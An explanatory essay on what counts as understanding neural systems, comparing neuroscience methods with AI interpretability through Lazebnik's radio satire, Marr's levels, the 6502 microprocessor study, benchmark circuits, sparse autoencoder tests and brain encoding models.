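# What counts as understanding a neural system: prediction, intervention and decomposition in brains and artificial networks

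## What does it mean to say that a brain or a network is understood?

Neuroscience is the study of nervous systems and how they produce perception, thought and movement. Researchers in a younger field, interpretability, ask the same kind of question about artificial neural networks, the computer programs behind most of today's AI. People in both fields say they want to understand the systems they study, but they disagree on what that would take.

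For most of the history of neuroscience, the obvious obstacle to understanding a brain was a shortage of data, but that is changing. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse about 70 million and a human 86 billion, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026). Researchers can now record tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals. They have mapped the wiring of an entire adult fly brain and built basic computer models that cover nearly all of its cells. Artificial networks never had this shortage, because anyone who has a network's file can read every number in it.

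### Neurons, units and weights

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when they excite it enough, sends a brief electrical pulse along a fibre. The pulse excites or inhibits other neurons through junctions called synapses. Synapses vary in strength, and experience changes their strength, which is a large part of how animals learn.

An artificial neural network keeps this outline and drops the biology. Its simple elements are units. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function:

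a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the function. The result, a, is the unit's activation. One common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 3 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of zero, the sum is −0.5 and the activation is 0. If the second weight is −0.5 instead, the activation is 0.5. Engineers stack units in layers. In a network that sorts pictures, the first layer takes in the brightness of each pixel, and the last might have one unit for "cat" and one for "dog".

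The network's weights start out random and are adjusted by a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After many repetitions, the network can sort pictures that were not among its examples.

### Complete information and a missing answer

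The code that defines and trains an object-recognition network can run to fewer than 100 lines, as Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out, and practitioners understand those lines well enough to teach them. Training then fills in millions of weights. Anyone may inspect them. Yet the two researchers admitted that, beyond gesturing at the weights and the arithmetic, they could not say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, and they knew of nobody who felt they could. (They also suspect that no short description of the weights may exist.)

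Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, had reached the same conclusion from neuroscience. They imagined being able to measure every connection and the activity of every cell while an animal behaves. They observed that researchers already have this access to artificial networks, also know the learning rule and every training example, and can run virtually any experiment they like. Yet researchers still lacked a meaningful understanding of these networks and a benchmark for recognising one.

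Since those two remarks were made, mechanistic interpretability, which looks for internal causes, has found a good deal of recognisable structure inside trained networks. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that this success has made the gap between seeing a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, and understanding the computation larger and subtler. Researchers in the field also do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

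### The biologist and the radio

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, ran into a similar problem in studying cells. He worked on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Colleagues were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, but the more facts they gathered, the less they seemed to understand. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Lazebnik looked for the flaw in biologists' methods by applying them to a broken transistor radio, a device that engineers already understand. The radio had about a hundred parts, roughly the number of molecules in a reasonably complex signalling pathway in a cell.

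His imaginary biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and study the ones that malfunction. A lucky postdoc finds a wire whose loss stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable metal object, which the field names the Most Important Component. A graduate student in another laboratory finds a graphite object, the Really Important Component, and shows that a radio can play without the first one. The two camps fight until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. (Readers who know old radios will have recognised two aerials and a waveband switch.)

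Eventually the biologists have a catalogue of every part and connection in the radio, and of what happens when each is missing. They can now repair a radio if the broken part looks different, for example if it is black and smells of burning but is red in working radios, because they can replace it. But old radios also have parts that someone must tune, and when several of those are set wrongly, the fault doesn't show in their appearance or wiring. A trained repairman could still find it. Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. Biologists draw the protein they are studying in the middle and connect it to everything else with arrows, whereas engineers draw circuit diagrams by fixed rules, so any engineer can read a diagram the same way, recognise familiar modules such as an amplifier, and calculate with the quantities written on it.

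Lazebnik's standard is that you understand a thing when you can fix it, and he claims that meeting this standard requires a formal, quantitative language. The essay is satire, and he concedes that he may exaggerate a bit. His own radio stayed broken, partly because the circuit diagram had gone missing. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) later applied the idea to a real chip.

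### Marr's three levels

A repairman also knows what a radio is for, which is hard to learn by removing parts. The vision scientist David Marr made knowing what a system is for part of the best-known account of what an understanding of the brain should contain.

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, recounts how physiologists in the 1950s and 1960s recorded from single neurons and found cells that respond to particular patterns, and later found what looked like hand detectors. He asked what anyone would learn from finding a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. The finding would show that the cell exists, but not why the brain has one or how to construct one from the outputs of simpler cells. Nor would it help a programmer make a computer do the same job.

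Marr's remedy was to ask about any information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level, the computational one, concerns what the device does and why. A cash register adds, and it adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for them in two piles should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr points out that these conditions together define addition.

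The second level is representation and algorithm, meaning how the device does the task. The number thirty-seven can be written as 37, as 100101 in binary or as XXXVII in Roman numerals, and the choice affects which procedures are easy. A cash register using decimal digits can add the rightmost column first and carry whenever a sum exceeds nine. The third level is the physical form. One register carries out this procedure with gears and another with transistors, and a child adding with a pencil may be following the same procedure.

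The levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing one is not enough to work out the others, and Marr wanted all three before he would call a device completely understood. The number of levels is not fixed. Marr's earlier paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* had four, with a separate level for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply the scheme to artificial networks. "This model completes sentences grammatically" is a top-level claim. A middle-level claim would be that the model first locates the subject, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, then picks the matching verb. A bottom-level claim would be that a particular set of units encodes singular and plural. Much of interpretability research has, in their judgement, concentrated on this bottom level.

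Ehud Ahissar, a neuroscientist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, objects to applying the top level to brains, arguing that nobody ever gave them a task. They evolved while managing to survive, and Ahissar thinks treating them as machines for solving known problems misleads more than it helps.

### Tests that scientists have proposed

Ahissar was answering a question that the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, put to twelve researchers for *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025). Three years earlier, the Centre had asked nine others a similar question, and Cashin-Garbutt (2022) collected their replies in *What does it mean to understand the brain?* Together, these answers and the papers above contain six different tests of understanding.

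- Predict it. Arjun Bharioke, who works in Basel, would be happy if he could look at a group of neurons, their connections and their activity, guess what one of them will do, and check the guess.
- Control it. Emily Murphy, a law professor, lists the ability to manipulate behaviour among the ways of understanding a brain.
- Repair it. This is Lazebnik's standard, and also that of Michele Basso, who as a girl watched her father mend broken hardware. For her, understanding means taking something apart, or breaking it, and getting it to work again.
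- Replace a part of it. On the version that Jonas and Kording set out, you understand a brain region when you can describe its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that an entirely synthetic component could take its place.
- Build one. Joe Paton, of the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon, calls this "the litmus test", though he would allow the builder to leave out much of the biological detail.
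- Explain it briefly. Zahid Padamsey, of the University of Edinburgh, wants to predict how the brain will react with as few parameters as possible.

The same achievement can pass one test of understanding and fail another. Padamsey says that if a supercomputer simulated every atom of a brain and got its behaviour right, we would still have understood nothing. Bharioke, too, would find a mere replica unsatisfactory. Ben Hayden, of the University of Minnesota, does not mind whether anyone understands the brain if a treatment eases addiction or depression. Peter Dayan, of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, thinks that a coarse description may be good enough for his questions but not satisfy a colleague with different ones.

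They also disagree about who would do the understanding. Murphy doubts that any single human brain could do it. Yarkoni (2018), in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, expects neuroscientists to gain vastly more knowledge collectively, but is not at all sure that any one of them will understand the brain much better as a result.

*Appreciating the variety of goals in computational neuroscience* (Kording, Blohm and colleagues, 2020) reports a rough survey in which 113 authors rated 251 of their own papers on twelve possible goals of a model, including realism at various scales, compactness, usefulness and beauty. On average, interpretability was rated the most important and clinical relevance the least, but ratings varied widely on most goals. Three underlying dimensions captured only 51 per cent of the variation, and the rest looked like individual preference. The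 sample was small and recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, so the averages deserve little weight. The spread is more informative, because even the people who ran the survey differed in their goals. Two of them had used linear systems theory, one to describe behaviour simply and the other to find the best possible solution to a problem.

Physicists have also disagreed about what counts as understanding. Lord Kelvin held in the nineteenth century that the test of understanding a subject in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) recounts how quantum theory then succeeded where mechanical models failed. Schrödinger complained that nobody could understand what they could not picture in space and time, and Heisenberg replied, in effect, that such understanding was possible.

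### Explanation, understanding and evidence

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three different questions as one: what an explanation is, what understanding is, and how anyone could tell that they have either.

Philosophers disagree about how an account must relate to a phenomenon to explain it. Carl Hempel thought that a good explanation is an argument in which the phenomenon follows from a general law and the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a metal bar, whose rusting we can infer from the damp air, the bar's composition and a law connecting these with rust. Others think that an explanation describes a mechanism, meaning parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021) describes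 neuroscience's standard example, the electrical pulse of a neuron, which is produced as channels in the cell's membrane open and close and let charged particles through. For James Woodward, an explanation shows what the phenomenon depends on, and so how it would change under various interventions.

According to de Regt and colleagues, a theory can explain a phenomenon, but only a person can use the theory to understand it. Kelp divides philosophers into those who think understanding is knowing a correct explanation and those who think it is a kind of ability. On a working definition that leaves this question open, a person understands a system when she can say how it produces its behaviour and what would happen if things were different. A person can also understand a theory well, and use it skilfully, even if the theory is wrong.

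The feeling of having understood something is poor evidence of understanding, because bad explanations, such as conspiracy theories, produce it too. The philosopher Carl Craver, whom Thompson quotes, warns that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". A few philosophers, including Peter Lipton and Stephen Grimm, do give this feeling some value as evidence. Michael Scriven argued in 1962 that we can test understanding objectively, as teachers do in every examination.

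Hu and colleagues point out that reading information off a system's activity shows that the information is there, but not that the system uses it. If researchers then change a part and the behaviour changes, they know that the part matters, but perhaps not what it does.

Lazebnik's radio example illustrates the difference between an explanation, understanding, and evidence of understanding. The circuit diagram explains how the radio makes music, even if nobody reads it. A repairman who can follow the diagram understands the radio. Getting it to play is evidence that he understands it, but weak evidence if he only replaced the part that smelled burnt.

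## Do the methods of neuroscience explain a machine whose workings are already known?

Lazebnik imagined biologists studying a radio. Jonas and Kording carried out a version of this thought experiment on a computer chip that engineers understand completely. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip as if it were a brain, then checked whether the results brought them closer to what the engineers know.

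The chip was the MOS 6502, which in nearly identical versions ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's video game console. A group called Visual6502 had stripped the casings from several chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out the connections between the 3,510 transistors, tiny switches that electrical signals turn on or off. The wiring diagram is accurate enough for a simulated chip to run the original games, and the simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

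The researchers treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was slow and had no joystick.

### The standard of success

Most computer science students learn how a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the right parts, and the arithmetic unit does the addition. The processor then repeats the cycle with the next instruction, which may send the result back to memory. The arithmetic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each consisting of a handful of transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped the methods of neuroscience would guide them towards this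 description.

### Seven analyses

The researchers began with the wiring. They had designed an algorithm to sort neurons into types by their connections, and they used it to group the transistors around three registers. Some groups made sense: one contained transistors that hold the chip's state, and two others contained mostly inverters, which turn "on" into "off". In a brain, these groups might have passed for cell types, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected a mixture of local and wider circuitry. The wiring diagram had made the simulation possible, yet the researchers knew of no method for working out from such a diagram what the system does.

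Next came lesions. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and noted whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two of them and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

The transistors make up things like adders, which do the same simple job for any program. Disabling a transistor can therefore stop only Donkey Kong even if the transistor isn't specialized for that game. Suppose one transistor handles the carry into the fourth digit of a sum. Disabling it will crash any game that needs this carry before its first frame, while other games will start normally. With different games or a longer run, the list of transistors that seem specific to Donkey Kong would probably change.

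A tuning curve shows how a neuron's activity varies with some property, such as the brightness of a light. Jonas and Kording drew tuning curves for transistors by counting each switch from off to on as a neuron's pulse and plotting the rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightnesses, but none of the five they show has a direct role in setting brightness. The tuning most likely arose because both the screen and the chip's work change from one stage of the game to the next.

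They also looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggested that the transistors acted independently, but a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in real neurons and often hope to use it to learn how neurons interact. The chip produced this pattern with very simple interactions between its transistors.

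Brain scanners and many electrodes pick up the combined activity of large numbers of neurons, so the researchers averaged the switching within regions of the chip. The averages looked much like brain signals. Each region had its own rhythms, and signal strength fell with frequency in roughly the way some neuroscientists take as a sign that the brain organises itself close to a tipping point. But the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information flowed.

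Granger causality is a statistical method for guessing which signals influence which. It starts by predicting a signal Y from its own past:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + a₂Y(t−2) + … + error

Then it adds the past of another signal, X:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + a₂Y(t−2) + … + b₁X(t−1) + b₂X(t−2) + … + error

X "Granger-causes" Y if adding X's past to Y's own past reduces the error in predicting Y. Applied to the average activity of each region of the chip, this method correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and when the chip ran the game Pitfall, it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

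Finally, the researchers analysed the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once. Dimensionality reduction approximates thousands of signals as mixtures of a few, in this case six. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they explain little about how it computes. The researchers could recognise them only because they had a list of 25 signals whose purpose they knew, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

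### Was the test fair?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience loved it and others accused him of attacking a straw man (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Science News, 2016). Terrence Sejnowski, of the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Unlike the chip, which a small team designed, brains evolved. They vary in their responses, have spare circuits that take over when others fail, and rewire themselves as they learn.

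Jonas and Kording grant these differences but argue that many of them should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it isn't noisy. This is a good answer to the objection that brains are more complicated, but a weaker answer to the objection that brains have spare circuits. A fault in any one of 44 per cent of the chip's transistors stops every game. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, contrasts this with an experiment on larval zebrafish, in which destroying small groups of neurons tended to change swimming subtly rather than abolish it. Lesions may therefore be more informative in brains than in chips, or misleading in different ways.

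Sejnowski's best point is that a chip's software is separate from its hardware, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". The difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall lies in the program the chip reads from memory, so no search among the transistors could have found it. A brain stores what it learns in its own connections, and some of its parts could in principle serve only one behaviour.

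Another objection is that starting up a video game is a poor experiment because it involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording agree, writing that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation at every step. Neuro4ML, an online neuroscience course, suggests recording and manipulating the transistors only while a player moves left. But neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that needs only one operation either.

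Damaging one part at a time is also a weak method. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) showed this with a small network that played Space Invaders, scoring 337 on average against 148 for random moves. Removing unit 0 made little difference to the score, but cutting only its connection to itself, which is also lost when the unit is removed, did more damage than any other single cut. So Fakhar and Hilgetag tried many combinations of lesions and calculated each part's average contribution to the score, a measure from game theory called the Shapley value. By this measure, unit 0 was the most important. To find out what it did, they still had to look inside the network, where they traced its importance to units inhibiting themselves and each other.

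Larger lesions can reveal real modules. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers after hammer blows, finds that those with faulty displays share damage to the video card, and correctly concludes that the display needs the card. Jonas and Kording accept that knocking out a whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they do not count knowing where a function is as understanding it. Benster instead proposes setting the inputs to one transistor and watching its output, then doing the same for a few transistors until the logic gates become clear, and then for an adder. With a wiring diagram, this might produce the engineers' description. But it requires knowing which groups of parts to test together, and as Benster says, nobody knows what the modules of a brain are, or whether it has a hierarchy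 of them.

This uncertainty also affects what counts as success. The 6502 has a textbook description in terms of registers and adders because people designed it that way. If brains have no such modules, a method that fails to find the chip's modules might still be suitable for brains. The false leads are harder to excuse, because the brightness-tuned transistors do not set brightness whether or not brains have modules. The study is therefore more convincing as a warning against inferring function from such results than as a prediction that neuroscience will fail. The warning also applies to broad claims about brains. *Testing our tools* (2016), a post on a linguistics blog, points out that if a digital chip produces brain-like data, such data cannot show that brains are not digital.

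Some of the methods partly worked, and a later study measured how well. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) disturbed the simulated chip's transistors one by one to find out which affected which, then tested how well several methods could infer this from recordings alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would score roughly 0.01, correlation and Granger causality both averaged 0.13 when the chip ran Donkey Kong. A network trained on known causes from one half of the chip averaged 0.48 on the other half. That is a large improvement, but it required known causes, which neuroscientists mostly lack. The effects also changed with time, even though the wiring stayed the same. Disturbing one transistor altered many others at one moment and hardly any at another.

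### Trained networks as test subjects

Sejnowski's objection about software does not apply to a trained network, because what the network has learned is in its weights. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using such networks to test the methods of neuroscience. They resemble brains more than a microprocessor does, because many simple units work in parallel and learning sets the connections. Researchers had already used them to question the popular method of looking for units with strong preferences for particular stimuli. In several studies, these units mattered less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would have expected, and strong preferences sometimes went with worse performance.

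Nobody knows how a trained network works either, so there is no answer to check a method's results against. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing, and because tests on tidy made-up data favour methods that find the simple mechanisms people already expect. She would instead test a method's explanation by using it to predict the result of a new experiment. Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits in noisy pictures, and an analysis separates its activity into a part that represents the digit and a part that represents the noise. If the analysis is right, deleting the noise part should make the network better at recognising digits. A method gets the highest grade only if its results suggest such an experiment and the experiment comes out as predicted.

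But a wrong explanation can also make a correct prediction. To find out how often this happens, researchers need networks whose workings they know.

### Networks with a known answer

Tracr, which appeared in 2023, makes such networks by translating a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. One program reads a string of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For "xax" the answers are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. In the network, one component marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and a later component averages the marks up to each position.

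Weights made in this way look different from trained weights. InterpBench, a collection from 2024, therefore contains versions of the networks that were retrained to have more natural-looking weights, with each component forced to keep its role. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing interpretability methods on both kinds of network.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 InterpBench circuits and asked what each component did. The agents could run their own experiments. They chose the right label from a list of five for 67 to 79 per cent of components, depending on the language model used, though always choosing the most common label would have scored 44 per cent. Their written descriptions scored an average of only 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1. The stronger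 models usually proposed sensible hypotheses, and made more of their mistakes when testing them.

Other researchers have tested the scores used to judge explanations, such as faithfulness, which measures how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the network's output when the experimenter overwrites everything outside the circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took ten InterpBench networks and replaced some of the connections in each known circuit with others, without changing its size. They then compared the circuits' faithfulness scores with how often each circuit gave the same answers as the full network on new inputs.

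The results depended heavily on what they used for the overwriting. In one network, when they overwrote with zeros, the worse circuit got the higher score in 72 per cent of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases it matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the better circuit. When they overwrote with activations from another input, this happened in 1 per cent of comparisons in the same network. They attribute the errors to overwriting, which changes the signals that reach the remaining parts, so those parts work under conditions that never occur in the intact network. One weakness of the study is that its measure of the "better" circuit also involves overwriting, so it does not directly measure closeness to the known mechanism.

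Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, compared more than thirty scores for judging explanations of a system. They tested them on ten systems, including a Tracr network and the 6502, using a correct explanation and some deliberately broken ones for each. Scores based on matching outputs, or on finding the right information inside the system, did not reliably distinguish the correct explanations from the broken ones. The best scores came from setting a variable in the explanation and the corresponding parts of the system, running both, and checking whether they still agreed. In six especially difficult tests, the only scores that caught every error were versions of this method that also disturbed the parts of the system the explanation had left out. About 30 interventions were usually enough, but detecting an explanation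 that is wrong only on rare inputs takes more, in proportion to how rare those inputs are.

So experiments can confirm the engineers' account of the 6502, provided that somebody supplies the account and says which transistors correspond to each part of it. Jonas and Kording were trying to discover the account, which is harder.

Researchers also use planted answers to test methods that look for features. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Three designs reproduced 67 to 73 per cent of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features, while a fourth found nearly all of them in one of two settings. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that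 features must generally be active extremely rarely to be fully recovered. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that another design improved its reconstructions without learning the true features. They argue that a design that fails on data made to fit its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real language model.

A method's success at finding a planted answer is weaker evidence than its failure. The InterpBench circuits that Khan and colleagues used average fewer than two components and carry out programs that a person wrote. Lindsay's worry about tidy test data fully applies to them, since training may produce computations that no programmer would think of.

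### Access to networks and to brains

Gao and Ganguli described complete access to artificial networks, which researchers do not yet have even for a worm with a few hundred neurons. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on a network exactly. Most networks have no internal noise, so the same input produces the same activations, and any difference after an intervention is due to it. A brain's response varies between trials, and the experiment itself may change the brain. After a lesion, other brain regions can take over some of the lost work, whereas Fakhar and Hilgetag's network kept its remaining weights fixed.

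Researchers can also study a network's history, because they can record from it or alter it at any stage of training. Nobody has a comparable record of an animal's experience and development.

Lindsay concludes that when researchers cannot explain an artificial network, their methods of analysis may be at fault, because they have access to all of the network's data. A neuroscientist with a puzzling result can instead blame an unrecorded brain region or a chemical signal that nobody measured.

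Some neuroscience methods need features that most artificial networks lack. One examines how noise in one neuron correlates with noise in another, and another examines rhythms in the combined activity of many cells. Researchers can add noise to a network, but Lindsay warns that their choice of noise is likely to affect the results. The old games chip is a better subject for testing the study of rhythms.

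## Is accurate prediction enough?

Lindsay would judge an explanation of a network by whether it predicts the result of a new experiment. Carl Hempel, who thought that an explanation is an argument from general laws, tied explanation and prediction more closely. In his view they had the same logical form and differed mainly in timing, because we predict an event before it happens and explain it afterwards. If that is right, a model that reliably predicts what a brain will do leaves little else to explain.

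### The flagpole and the oracle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out Hempel's conditions for explaining an event: the premises must be true, they must include a law of nature that the argument needs, and the event must follow from them. To explain where Mars is tonight, an astronomer calculates its position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's position and velocity at some earlier time. The astronomer could have used the same calculation a year ago to predict tonight's position.

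The best-known counterexample is a flagpole. If the pole has height h and the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, then, because light travels in straight lines, the shadow has length

s = h / tan θ

With a 10-metre pole and the sun at 30 degrees, the shadow is about 17.3 metres long, and the height of the pole helps to explain why. But anyone can rearrange the equation:

h = s × tan θ

The shadow's length can also be used to predict the pole's height. The argument meets all of Hempel's conditions and gives the right answer, yet no one would say that the pole is 10 metres tall because its shadow is 17.3 metres long. The usual diagnosis is that explanations must cite causes, and the shadow's length doesn't cause the pole's height.

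The two equations also differ in whether they correctly predict the effects of changes. The first gives the right shadow length after someone saws two metres off the pole, but the second gives the wrong pole height after someone shortens the shadow by shining a lamp on its end.

A second thought experiment replaces the equations with an oracle whose predictions are always right. De Regt and Dieks (2003) use it in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, where they look for a general criterion for when scientists find a theory intelligible. They argue that the oracle is not a scientific theory because "we want to be able to grasp how the predictions are generated" (quoted in Chirimuuta, 2020, *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*). *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* likewise treats prediction as only one criterion of understanding. A person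 may know how an object will behave without being able to put that knowledge into words, as science requires.

How much the oracle leaves out depends on what it can predict. If it only forecasts what will happen when nobody interferes, its users can't learn from it whether the pole causes the shadow or the reverse. They can work out the causes if it also forecasts the result of any experiment they describe. For example, they can ask whether sawing off part of the pole shortens the shadow, and whether using a lamp to shorten the shadow shortens the pole. Neuroscientists now have models that make some of these predictions very well and others badly or not at all.

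### How an encoding model works

An encoding model predicts how a neuron will respond to something outside it, such as a picture. Chirimuuta writes it as a function:

neural response = f(external state)

Researchers used to write f by hand. For example, a simple model of a visual neuron adds up the light in one part of the view and subtracts the light in another, so anyone can see that more light in the first part will raise the response. Newer models take f from a trained network, which usually makes them harder to follow.

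Suppose the aim is to predict neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Experimenters show the monkey many pictures, several times each, and record the responses. Then they put the same pictures through a network that already recognises objects, and read off the activations in one of its layers. For each neuron, they look for the weighted sum of these activations that comes closest to the recorded responses:

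predicted response = β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + βₙaₙ

The a's are the activations. The fitting procedure chooses the β's and leaves the network's own weights unchanged. The experimenters then predict the response to each picture they kept out of the fitting and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same input. Researchers therefore use the differences between repeats to estimate how well a perfect model could do, and divide by that:

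normalised score = measured correlation / highest attainable correlation

If a model reaches 0.4 where a perfect one would reach 0.8, its normalised score is 0.5.

Brain-Score turned this procedure into a competition. The platform ranks models on a leaderboard by how well they predict a set of benchmarks, such as neural recordings, as The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes. A high rank means that a weighted sum of the network's activations tracks the neurons' responses, but the network and the brain may compute those values differently.

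### Models trained on recordings

A network can also be trained directly on brain activity instead of on object recognition, as Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) did in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. Their network has four modules. The first uses eye tracking to calculate what the mouse saw of the screen, and the second processes its running and pupil size. The third, a large core, turns the video and these signals into features. The fourth, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the core's features at one place in the picture. The network's predictions were 25 to 46 per cent more accurate than those of the previous best model of this kind when both were trained on the same recordings.

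The more important result concerned new animals. Wang and colleagues trained a core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, covering around 66,000 neurons, and then froze it. For each new mouse they fitted only the other three modules. Less than 30 minutes of recording per mouse was enough to bring the median normalised score above 0.65, whereas a network trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. (A score of 0.65 corresponds to about 42 per cent of the variation that a perfect model could predict, so there is a good deal left.)

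The core also helped with kinds of stimuli not used in training: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, noise patterns and clouds of moving dots. On the striped patches, models with the frozen core scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, while models without it needed over an hour. The fitted model also carried information about anatomy, though it had been given none, and could classify types of neuron in a dataset with more than 70,000 cells.

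The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* draws on earlier neuroscience to explain why a core trained on eight mice also works for a ninth. Neurons in a brain area take part in collective patterns of activity that are similar across animals doing the same thing. A network trained on many animals can learn these patterns, and then it only has to learn how a new mouse's neurons take part in them. On this account, the transfer is a finding about brains that was made through prediction.

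Meta's TRIBE v2 does something similar for people at a much coarser scale. It predicts functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that lag behind neural activity by several seconds. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) reports using over 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) describes how existing networks for video, sound and language, with their weights frozen, feed a transformer that makes one prediction per second for each point on the brain's surface. Each of the 20,484 points represents a very large number of neurons.

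TRIBE v2 predicted several times more accurately than traditional linear encoding models, including for new people and new tasks. Its makers also simulated classic vision and language experiments in the model and recovered many of the results established over decades with real subjects. But *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that they did not check for three of the best-replicated facts about the sensory brain. One is that neighbouring points in early visual cortex respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. The model averages its video features over the picture before using them, which ought to discard much of the information about where things are. A scientist who used the model to study how the brain responds to location in the visual field could therefore mistake an effect of this averaging for a fact about people.

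### Images made to drive neurons

If a model is good enough, researchers can use it to search for the picture that it predicts will excite a chosen neuron most, then show that picture to the animal. This is a much harder test than predicting responses to more photographs, because the search tends to find any weakness in the model.

In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) fitted a network trained on object recognition to neurons in macaque V4, an area midway along the visual pathway. They then used the network to generate images designed to excite particular recording sites. These images, which looked like nothing in nature, produced responses about 40 per cent stronger on average than the best natural images had. The researchers also partly succeeded in exciting one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, even where the sites responded to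 overlapping parts of the view.

In the same year, Walker and colleagues did the same for the first visual area of the mouse cortex, V1, in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. Textbooks describe the ideal stimulus for a V1 neuron as a small patch of blurred stripes. The model's images had more complicated shapes, and when the researchers showed them to the same mice, the neurons responded more strongly to them than to the control stimuli. The researchers had used the model to find an error in the textbook description.

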